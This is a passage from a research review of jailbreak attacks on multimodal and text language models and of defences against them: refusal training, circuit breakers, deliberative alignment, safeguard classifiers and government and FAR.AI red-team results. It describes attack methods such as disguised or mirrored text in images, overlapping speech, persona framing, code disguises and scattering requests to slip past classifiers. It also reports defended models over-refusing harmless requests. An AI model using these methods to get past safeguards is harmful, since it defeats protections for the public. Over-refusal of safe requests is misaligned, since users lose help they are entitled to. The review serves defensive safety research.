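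Video may be a greater problem than still images. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, tested eight models on 2,920 videos made of short clips related to a harmful request. Attacks succeeded more often with video than with images, and more often when the video was moving rather than static and when its clips were more varied. Few other studies are available for comparison, as only four of those that Jain and colleagues compared specifically target video.

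### Speech

Models do not show the same general weakness with speech. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models on harmful requests given as text and as recordings, in English and Chinese. Without a jailbreak, the models refused spoken requests about as often as written ones. Gemini 3 Pro refused spoken requests more often, at 92.1% compared with 82.5% for English text. Jailbreak techniques reduced refusals in both forms, but more in text. The models tended to give long, detailed answers to text and short refusals to speech.

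By contrast, *Now You Hear Me* (2026) reports that speech can strengthen attacks that wrap a request in a story. Across three sets of requests, the spoken version succeeded against GPT-4o Realtime on 55.00% to 66.67% of requests, compared with 40.00% to 44.42% for text. On one of these sets, speech raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash from 73.00% to 86.00%. Qwen2.5-Omni was slightly less vulnerable to the spoken version. Whether speech helps an attacker depends on the attack and the model, as it did with Hughes and colleagues' repeated attempts.

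The models in VoxSafeBench did much worse when the words were harmless and the risk lay in the sound. In one test, a child asked how to do something suitable only for adults, such as using a power drill. GPT-4o-Audio answered every request directly. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on this test, took the child's voice into account only 49.3% of the time. When the researchers instead wrote that the speaker was a child, the best text model responded appropriately 92.5% of the time. The leading speech models could usually identify a child's voice when asked, so they failed to act on something they could detect. This resembles the failure with harmful videos, although a child asking about a drill isn't attempting a jailbreak.

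Wang and colleagues tested something closer to an attack, using overlapping speech to place a harmful instruction behind a harmless spoken request. Of the resulting unsafe responses, between 46.8% and 81.6% were to instructions that the same model handled safely when it heard them alone. Kimi-Audio gave unsafe responses to only 5.1% of the English recordings, but it would have handled every instruction in that 5.1% safely without the overlap.

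### Which property of an image matters

Attack images differ from ordinary ones in many ways, so we can't tell from a high success rate which difference made them work. Some researchers attribute their success to a crowded layout that distracts the model, and others to a picture whose content fits the request. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues examined four families of published attacks. FigStep shows the request as ordinary text, while MML disguises the text, for example by mirroring it. CS-DJ spreads parts of the request across a collage with other pictures, and VisCo builds a misleading context around an image. The table shows their success rates on the 313 requests.

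| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GLM-4.1V-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 0% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 73% |
| MML (mirrored) | 81% | 2% | 90% | 96% | 78% |
| MML (Base64) | 83% | 0% | 41% | 95% | 39% |
| CS-DJ | 28% | 32% | 29% | 60% | 84% |
| VisCo | 26% | 3% | 24% | 57% | 67% |

To separate the possible causes, the researchers kept the harmful instruction the same and changed the images. They measured how much fine detail each image had and how closely the image matched the request. They also recorded the number of tiles and whether the tiles were photographs or computer-generated scenes. They attributed an effect to one property only if the other measured properties had stayed the same.

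Only one result met this standard. The researchers filled the spare tiles of the CS-DJ collage with generated scenes that matched each request, then swapped in scenes made for other requests. Shuffling the scenes this way lowered the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by 11.9 percentage points. A similar test within categories of harm lowered it by 8.9 points, but that test reused many of the same images, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. None of the other four models showed a significant effect. The Qwen result is also somewhat uncertain, because replacing the automatic judge could change success rates by around 10 points.

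Chen and colleagues also found mistakes in their earlier tests of whether crowded images distract a model. Success on Gemma had risen by 46 points as the number of tiles grew from one to 12, but the images with fewer tiles had left out the written parts of the request, so the model had nothing harmful to read. The corrected test kept the layout and writing fixed and varied only how many different pictures filled the other tiles. Success rates on Gemma were 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4% with one, three and nine pictures. A small rise on Qwen could have been due to chance. The variety of pictures therefore seems to matter little, but the effect of the number of tiles remains unknown.

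An incidental difference in padding and borders was more strongly associated with success than the shuffled scenes were. Two versions of the collage succeeded on 60% and 41% of requests to Gemma. Researchers who compare attacks without controlling for such details could easily credit the wrong cause. Simple filters also look unpromising, since neither the amount of detail in a tile nor its file size reliably separated attack tiles from ordinary photographs.

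### How well closed models resist

Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost completely resisted four of the five attacks, but the collage attack succeeded on 32% of requests, about as often as on GPT-4o. GPT-4o completely resisted plain typographic images but failed on more than 80% of requests when the writing was disguised. A developer who tests only one type of image could badly misjudge a model's resistance.

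The firmest evidence that images reduce refusals in recent closed models comes from paired text and image requests to GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. Both are lighter than their makers' best models, so it is still uncertain how much images reduce refusals in the leading models of late 2026. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested typographic images on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but didn't compare them with plain text, so their results can't show whether the images lowered refusal.

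## What further training repairs and what it undoes

MMAligner and ReGap made models refuse more harmful image requests with a modest amount of further training, so developers can evidently repair some of the weakness. Researchers have tried many more repairs for text. Most look excellent in the papers that introduce them, but a repair can fail against attacks its inventors didn't test, or make a model refuse harmless requests.

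### Training on known attacks

Adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers, alternates between attack and repair. A search looks for inputs that make the current model give harmful answers, and training then teaches the model to refuse them. Ideally, the weights θ would solve

min_θ E_x [ max_x̃ P_θ(harmful answer | x̃) ]

Here E_x is the average over harmful requests x, and the maximum is taken over every version x̃ of a request that an attacker could write. Nobody can search all those versions, so in practice the training covers one or a few kinds of attack.

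The R2D2 method trains a model on suffixes like those that Zou, Wang and colleagues found by automated search. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared an R2D2 model with an ordinary chat model, both built on Mistral 7B. Suffixes worked on 7.8% of harmful requests to the R2D2 model and 88.7% of those to the ordinary model. When a second language model rewrote the requests instead, the rates were 59.9% and 69.5%, so R2D2 protected mainly against the kind of attack it had trained on. The R2D2 model also scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, with 6.00 compared with 7.60 for the ordinary model. The two models had different earlier training, so R2D2 may not explain all of the difference in scores.

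### Training against disturbed internal states

Latent adversarial training alters a model's internal representations instead of searching for text. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed the representations of a harmful request, within a size limit, to make a harmful answer as likely as possible, then trained the model to refuse anyway. Representations are continuous, so gradients can find effective changes quickly, as they do with images. The hope is that different jailbreaks disturb a model's internal state in similar ways, so that this training would also protect against prompts nobody has written yet.

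On Llama 2 7B, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, using less than 1/700 of the computation. On Llama 3 8B, the highest success rate among the attacks tested fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. Ordinary refusal training alone had brought it down to 14.3%. The model's score on the MMLU exam fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests.

### Circuit breakers

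Zou, Phan and colleagues wanted a defence that didn't depend on the attack. An attacker can phrase a request in endless ways, but the model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer. Their circuit breakers make those states unusable, so that a model which has begun a harmful answer drifts into a refusal or nonsense. The training minimises

L = a · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b · ‖k − k′‖

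Here h and h′ are the representations of a harmful answer in the original model and in the model being trained, and k and k′ are the corresponding representations of harmless text. The first part reaches zero when h′ is perpendicular to h, and the second keeps the model's processing of harmless text as it was. Training starts with all the weight on the first part and ends with equal weight on both.

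Training with circuit breakers cut the average success rate on Llama 3 8B from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten tests, nine of them attacks. Average scores on tests of ability fell by less than 1%, but refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. A LLaVA model trained the same way, with images in the training data, complied with 84% fewer harmful requests than the original when the requests came with optimised attack images. However, those images were optimised only to make the model start its answer agreeably. Circuit breakers also act later in the answer, so an attacker who knew this would optimise for something else.

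The text results held for only weeks. One of the original tests used an attack that replaces tokens with continuous vectors, which succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) improved that attack in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* and reached 100% on both. As they point out, the attack needs the model's weights, so it matters mostly for open models. But Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks later reached 100% too.

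### What the repairs had missed

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that these different repairs kept failing because they had solved only half the problem. Adversarial training looks for the worst disturbance close to each training request, but it can't protect against requests missing from the training set, such as a training request reworded in the past tense.

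The researchers looked for missing requests with a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a harmful answer to a question that might have prompted it. Addepalli and colleagues had used the same idea with an ordinary language model. When given the diffusion model's questions, a Llama model with latent adversarial training gave harmful answers to 94% of requests, and one with circuit breakers did so for 92%.

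Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), trains a model on such questions while disturbing its representations of them. Both parts were necessary. A model trained on the questions alone resisted new ones fairly well, but random changes to the prompt still succeeded on 88% of requests. Variety in the training questions also helped. New questions of this kind succeeded 54% of the time after training with one question per harmful request, and 22% after training with 16. The gain didn't come just from having more data, because the rate was 61% when the researchers used the 16 generated questions least likely to draw a harmful answer.

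*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, October 2026) retested the released versions of these defences on 100 harmful requests. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, counting repetition of the plain request as an attack. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

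| Further training | Suffix search | Rewriting by a second model | Random changes | Generated questions | Any attack | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 70% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 11% | 56% | 0% | 92% | 96% | 52.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 48% | 59% | 92% | 98% | 79.2% |
| DAT | 2% | 38% | 0% | 15% | 47% | 42.4% |
| Self-distillation | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 8% | 44.0% |

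Both older defences still stopped most suffixes, and latent adversarial training stopped random changes completely. But neither gave general protection, because an attacker who could choose the method succeeded on nearly every request. DAT lost less of its protection. Hu and colleagues had reported that at least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests to Llama and 18% to Qwen 2.5 14B, and in the retest the figures were 47% and 44%. Nearly all of the change came from the rewriting attack, whose success rate on Qwen rose from 0% to 35%. Both tests used the same released model, so the difference must come from how the testers ran or scored the attack.

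The last row shows the self-distillation method that Akhondzadeh and colleagues propose. A model under attack writes an answer, while a frozen copy that sees only the plain request predicts each next token of that answer. Training moves the model's predictions towards the copy's. Because the answer may already have begun to comply, the model can learn to stop complying partway through. DAT had mostly taught Qwen a single refusal sentence, which made up 99.66% of its replies to plain harmful requests. When the researchers supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the DAT model no longer refused directly and mostly produced broken text, while the self-distilled model still refused in a substantial share of cases. The self-distilled model's low attack success rates need an independent retest, though, because its training used the same families of attack as the test, with different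 harmful requests.

### The cost in harmless requests

A model can pass any jailbreak test by refusing everything. After three rounds of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on attacked requests, attacks no longer succeeded on any of the training requests, but the model answered only 3.6% of the safe requests in XSTest. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore also train on harmless conversations. After one round of self-distillation, a Llama model answered 75.6% of the safe XSTest requests when these conversations were included and none when they were left out.

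Even so, the final models refuse far too much. Self-distillation cut the share of safe requests that Qwen answered from 84.0% to 31.2%, and the model called stopping a Python program inappropriate before explaining how to do it. Its MMLU score hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at exam results would miss the damage. The measured refusal rate also depends on which harmless requests are used. Sheshadri and colleagues' 99.8% figure came from requests written by GPT-4 and a search for stock refusal phrases, whereas the retest found that a model with latent adversarial training answered barely half of XSTest. Circuit breakers seem to cause almost no extra refusals by this measure, but Hu and colleagues point out that the circuit-breaker training data included XSTest.

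### Reasoning over written rules

The methods described so far teach refusal by example, and the model has to infer the rule. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules themselves to models that reason before they answer. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant safety rules in the system prompt and has the model write out its reasoning about them before answering. It then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall the rules when they are not in the prompt. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to reward good answers, with a reward model that is given the rules.

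This should help most against mismatched generalisation. In OpenAI's example, a user disguises a request with a simple letter-substitution code. The model decodes it in its reasoning, identifies the trick and refuses. Once the request is in plain words, it no longer matters that the safety data contained few encoded requests.

OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also answered more of the safe requests. That would be a better trade-off than any repair in the table offers. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, and the jailbreaks came from a public collection rather than being designed for o1. Later OpenAI models have withstood a good deal of testing, but outsiders can't tell how much of that is due to deliberative alignment.

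Outsiders can study the method in open models, where a small "student" usually learns from the reasoning of a stronger "teacher". Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, combined seven teachers with six students of up to 14 billion weights. Larger teachers were safer but didn't reliably produce safer students. A weak teacher could greatly reduce a student's general ability, as when Qwen 2.5 14B lost 48% to 57% of its performance after learning from a model with 1.5 billion weights.

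The students also remained inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers per request, many requests that had drawn an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. An attacker can therefore repeat a refused request until the model gives an unsafe answer. The unsafe answers had internal representations closer to those of the student before its safety training, which suggests that the old behaviour survived alongside the new. Choosing the answer least like the old model's cut attack success by an average of 28.2% to 35.4% on three sets of requests, but also lowered scores on two tests of ability by 7.6% and 11.4%. These results are weak evidence about OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI does not describe training them to learn from a teacher.

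### Tying harm recognition to refusal

If a model can detect harm and still answer, as Zhao and colleagues found, a repair might strengthen the link between the two. Before attempting this, *HARC*, a paper from July 2026, compared three families of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B and found that they disturb different signals:

- Giving the model a persona left the harm signal strong but suppressed the refusal signal.
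- Having a second language model rewrite the request suppressed the harm signal, while the refusal signal stayed active.
- Disguising the request as programming code suppressed both.

Only the persona attack fits the pattern Zhao and colleagues described. The rewriting result is odd because the model answered even though its refusal signal was active. At least in the layer shown, the refusal direction alone can't have determined whether the model refused. With personas and rewriting, both signals were strong once the model was writing its harmful answer, but by then it was too late to refuse. With code, the signals recovered only moderately.

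The repair trains both signals to be active together. Let p be the cosine similarity between the request's representation and the harm direction, and q the same for the refusal direction, which the method measures just before the answer. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − q)

where m is the strength that both signals should reach. If m were 0.5, a persona attack with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1 would incur a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the missing refusal signal. For harmless requests, the penalty applies when either signal is above zero. The same rule covers the first 32 tokens of the answer, and further terms reward explicit refusals and keep answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

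The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Refusals of safe XSTest requests also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the same data left Llama with an attack success rate of 15.7% and made it refuse 23.9% of the safe requests, so the coupling itself seems to help. Some other methods blocked more attacks. RepBend, for example, cut the success rate on Qwen to 1.9%, but the model also refused every safe request in XSTest.

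Code disguises still worked on 29.0% of requests to the repaired Llama, down from 35.0% before the repair, because the method strengthens an existing signal and these requests produced little of it. The researchers didn't test an attack designed with knowledge of the repair. Given what happened to circuit breakers, the figures for the other attacks may hold only against attackers who don't know about it.

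### Repairs for images

VLGuard is a dataset that applies the simplest repair, adding the missing training examples, to images. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) paired harmful requests that include pictures with refusals, and harmless requests with ordinary answers. Developers can mix this data into a model's visual training or fine-tune on it afterwards. Either way, the success rates of several black-box attacks fell, in many cases to nearly zero, with little or no loss of helpfulness. Those attacks already existed, so the results don't show how well the repaired models would resist an attacker who knew what they had learned to refuse.

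Safety training may not need images to protect a model against attacks that use them. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024), Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues trained models that could already process images on text alone, to make harmful answers less likely. Across six datasets, attacks then succeeded less than 8% of the time, whether they used text alone or text with images. Adding images to the training brought no further benefit and took up to six times as much computation.

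This seems to contradict the evidence that refusals learned from text often fail when a picture is present. The order of training may partly explain the difference. Developers usually train a language model to refuse before training it to process images, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues did their safety training afterwards, when the same network already processed both images and text. Their method also directly lowers the probability of harmful answers, so it may depend less on whether the model recognises the request as harmful.

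Later work supports the carry-over only under certain conditions. Refusal directions computed from text worked far better on videos in two Qwen models than in InternVL 3.5, so the model's design matters. ReGap's results suggest that text training carries over better when image representations lie close to those of text. Text training still doesn't protect against harm that appears only in pictures.

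### How later training weakens refusal

Developers and their customers often keep training a model after its safety fine-tuning. Experiments by Cao and colleagues showed that this can undo the safety fine-tuning even when the new data is harmless. Although such data contains no instruction to stop refusing, training on it rewards the model for answering, and it includes few examples that would keep the model refusing harmful requests.

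Teaching a text model to process images is training of this kind. Developers often adjust the language model's weights while it learns to answer questions about pictures. Zong and colleagues found that this made models forget refusals the underlying language model had learned, and that the visual training data contained some harmful material. A multimodal model's refusals can therefore be weaker even when no image is present. This could partly explain why LLaVA refused so few plain-text requests in the MMAligner tests, though those tests didn't include the language model LLaVA was built on.

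How much a model's refusals weaken after further training depends on both its earlier safety data and the new data. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (ACL 2026), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues measured how similar the two datasets' representations were inside a model. Refusals weakened more when the datasets were similar, and harmfulness scores were up to 10.33% lower when they were not. One plausible reason is that training on similar inputs changes how the model responds to the kinds of request it had learned to refuse.

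A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could apply this finding by giving each customer a starting model whose safety data is unlike the customer's own data. The gain is modest, 10.33% in the best case. The finding may also conflict with Hu and colleagues' advice to cover as many kinds of harmful request as possible, because broader safety data will resemble more of the customers' data.

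Repairs differ in how well they survive later training. MMAligner's repair largely survived training on ordinary image instructions, but HARC's failed after training on about 160 harmful examples. The HARC paper attributes this to the narrowness of its repair, which preserves the model's other abilities but also makes the repair easier to reverse.

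## Classifiers and other safeguards around the model

Training a model to resist jailbreaks often makes it refuse more harmless requests, and later training can undo the protection. For these reasons, the developers of the most secure models now also use safeguard classifiers, separate programs that check a conversation and can stop it even if the model would have answered. Timm and colleagues date this change to 2025, when Anthropic introduced such a system with Claude Opus 4 in May and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent in July.

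Because a classifier has only one task, developers can make it strict about biological weapons without changing how the model answers other questions, and they can retrain it when a new attack appears.

### Screening inputs, internal activity and outputs

An input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers. It can stop an obviously harmful request but may miss a disguised one. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. A useful answer has to contain the forbidden information however the user phrased the request, so this check catches many disguised requests that the input classifier misses. It can still miss an encoded answer.

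A third kind of safeguard monitors what happens inside the model. A probe can look for signs of harm in the model's representations, or a monitor can read the hidden reasoning the model writes before its answer. Timm and colleagues recommend reading the reasoning because content disguised in the final answer may appear there in plain words.

Several imperfect layers can work well together. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the model's refusal half the time and past each of two classifiers 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, it gets past all three only 0.5% of the time. But attackers look for inputs that defeat every layer at once, so the real rate is likely to be higher.

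False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be, because very few exchanges are harmful. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and a classifier catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges. In a million exchanges, it will catch nine or ten real attempts and block about 500 harmless exchanges.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first system had an input classifier and an output classifier, both fine-tuned language models. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. A helpful-only model wrote requests and answers of each kind, and other programs translated and paraphrased them or disguised them with known jailbreaks. The classifiers learned from these examples. The developers can cover a new danger by changing the list and generating new examples.

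The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate gets too high. The user can therefore start reading before the model has finished writing.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model, and none matched that model's detail on more than five.

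Many of the partial successes exploited the grading. Some testers reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected points. The bounty program also exposed a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

Sharma and colleagues also used a simple model to estimate how this protection would affect a long scientific process. They assumed that an attacker as good as their best tester would get a detailed answer at 60% of the steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers throughout a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A real attacker could retry a failed step or look the answer up elsewhere, so the true chance may be higher.

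The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict for general use. Sharma and colleagues built a second version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and a constitution about chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of jailbreak types left out of its training from 86% to less than 5%. It also raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. The extra refusals were more noticeable in conversations about chemistry. No one had spent thousands of hours attacking this version, so the evidence for its security comes from automated tests.

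Another test compared the layers on a sample of prompts from the bounty program. These prompts worked 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one that had learned to refuse. Adding an input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The drop from 16% to 14% is a poor measure of safety fine-tuning, because the testers had often changed the meaning of the questions and many of the prompts no longer asked for anything harmful. The 86% rate came from a different set of prompts, all of which worked on a model without safety training.

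### A cheaper system that reads both sides

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, describe two weaknesses of the first design. An attacker can scatter a request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, which hides it from the input classifier. An attacker can also have the model use innocent words for dangerous things, which hides the answer from an output classifier that hasn't seen the request. Disguises can make the model less competent. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. This difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's competence less.

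The researchers solved this with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was more secure but cost 50% more to run. They then reduced the cost by having a small classifier check everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal, the small classifier can be allowed to raise many false alarms.

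The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. The probe multiplies each number in the model's representations by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A score above zero means harm is more likely than not. The model has already calculated its representations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

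A single alarming word could push the probe's score up, so training uses the average over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, so the text still counts as harmless. Training also gives the most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. Otherwise, the probe would learn to treat the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as suspicious.

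The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing. This nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Together, they did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier and combines the two scores.

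Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The table shows how much computing each version uses relative to the first design.

| System | Testers' attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
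|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, a large and well-established saving. The refusal rate fell from 0.073% in the retested version of the first design to 0.05%. Comparing the new rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported would overstate the improvement.

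The gain in security is less certain. If testers had found weaknesses at the same rate as in the first design, they would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. In 1,736 hours of testing the final system, no attack got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail. The bounty program had produced a similar result for the two-stage system, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Researchers have since published other attacks that get past classifiers of this kind.

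### What government testers found

AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023 and found universal jailbreaks for every system, but some were much harder to find than others. It compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Its experts broke the first in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as much effort, and required a new attack.

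AISI warns against inferring a general trend from two models. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. Models that resisted requests about biology were often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects, partly because developers had built their extra classifiers only for biology. AISI adds that a field with few legitimate uses may be easier to protect without blocking harmless work.

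More capable models weren't reliably safer. AISI compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found that the scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that security depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into it.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI tried to measure these differences between developers under the same conditions. Timm and colleagues collected 67 published or adapted techniques and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The attacks targeted 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers usually set the models to reason at length before answering, which tends to make them harder to jailbreak.

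Running every attack on every request would have been impractical, so the researchers tested attacks in three stages. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 others. Attacks that passed both stages were tested on all 72 requests in the field, and those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks. A reply counted as a success only if automatic judges found that it complied, answered the original request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

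The table shows how many universal jailbreaks each search found in July 2026. The average cost is what FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found.

| Model | Random search | Expert's choices | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

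An attacker who wanted only one jailbreak would usually pay more than the average, because many successful attacks were variations on the same idea and checking that a jailbreak works reliably also costs money. The total would still be small. Timm and colleagues estimate $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the field and excluding biology.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical limit. The researchers calculated what one jailbreak would cost if about three in every 1,000 random combinations worked. At that rate, a search of 1,000 would still find none about 5% of the time. A universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could be much rarer, or might not exist among these combinations at all. The figure also applies only to someone searching at random with FAR.AI's toolkit.

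In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so the limit of $14,200 applies to Grok and Gemini there too. The announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* nevertheless describes $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested". FAR.AI's own technical results contradict this, since even the expert's choices produced no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. Those choices had produced ten for the previous version, Grok 4.3, which suggests that the developer had strengthened Grok's defenses in biology in particular.

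The judges may have made biology look safer than it was. When people checked 600 replies, they found that the judges had missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology, but had wrongly marked only 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes. If the judges missed a third of successes at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The ten jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 show that an attack could still reach it. Missed successes probably don't explain the zeros for Claude and GPT, because people who checked 200 random replies from earlier models in those two families found no successful jailbreaks.

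### Why the two sets of results differ

AISI broke every system it tested, while FAR.AI found two that it couldn't break, mainly because they attacked in different ways. AISI's experts studied one system at a time and changed their approach until something worked. FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that learn from the target's responses because a separate search for each request and model would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that such methods can work especially well on the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

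The attacks also differ in cost and in how they used their queries. Seven hours of an expert's time costs far less than $14,200, so a skilled attacker might pay less than FAR.AI's figure. AISI's later automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers took hundreds of thousands of queries, all used to adapt to one system. FAR.AI also sent several hundred thousand prompts, but spread them over many attacks and several models.

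The two sets of results are compatible, partly because they cover different periods. AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, while FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, after their developers had spent about nine more months improving their defences. By mid-2026, ready-made attacks no longer broke these two systems, which were the best protected, but still broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheaply. FAR.AI's tests can't show whether AISI's experts would also have failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

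### Models that anyone can download

None of these outside safeguards can stop someone who runs an open-weight model themselves. AISI points out that such a user can switch off the classifiers as well as remove the trained refusals. Its experts broke open-weight models about as quickly as the worst-protected closed ones.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, for example, used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, to write many of their harmful test requests and the answers behind the checklists. They also chose open-weight models to rate the requests, because commercial models often refused.

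Protecting only the closed models can still give governments and companies time to prepare. AISI calls the delay before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". It estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. If that gap holds, safeguards on a leading closed model may delay misuse by less than a year, unless developers of open models keep the dangerous knowledge out of their training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

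### Safeguards on the leading models of late 2026

Anthropic's most capable public models now depend heavily on classifiers. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5% of sessions at launch in June, and that some of the flagged requests were harmless. This burdens users much more than the December 2025 system, which refused 0.05% of queries, even allowing for the difference between a session and a query. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, Fable 5 did only about as well as Opus 4.8, because flagged requests kept going to the older model. The classifiers can evidently withhold most of a model's extra ability from users who don't try to get around them.

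Anthropic has changed the classifiers several times since. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, it had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique behind the suspension in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In August, Anthropic loosened the system to reduce false alarms, so that it blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. Work such as virology and toxicology remained off limits, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, before this change, so its biology result describes the stricter settings.

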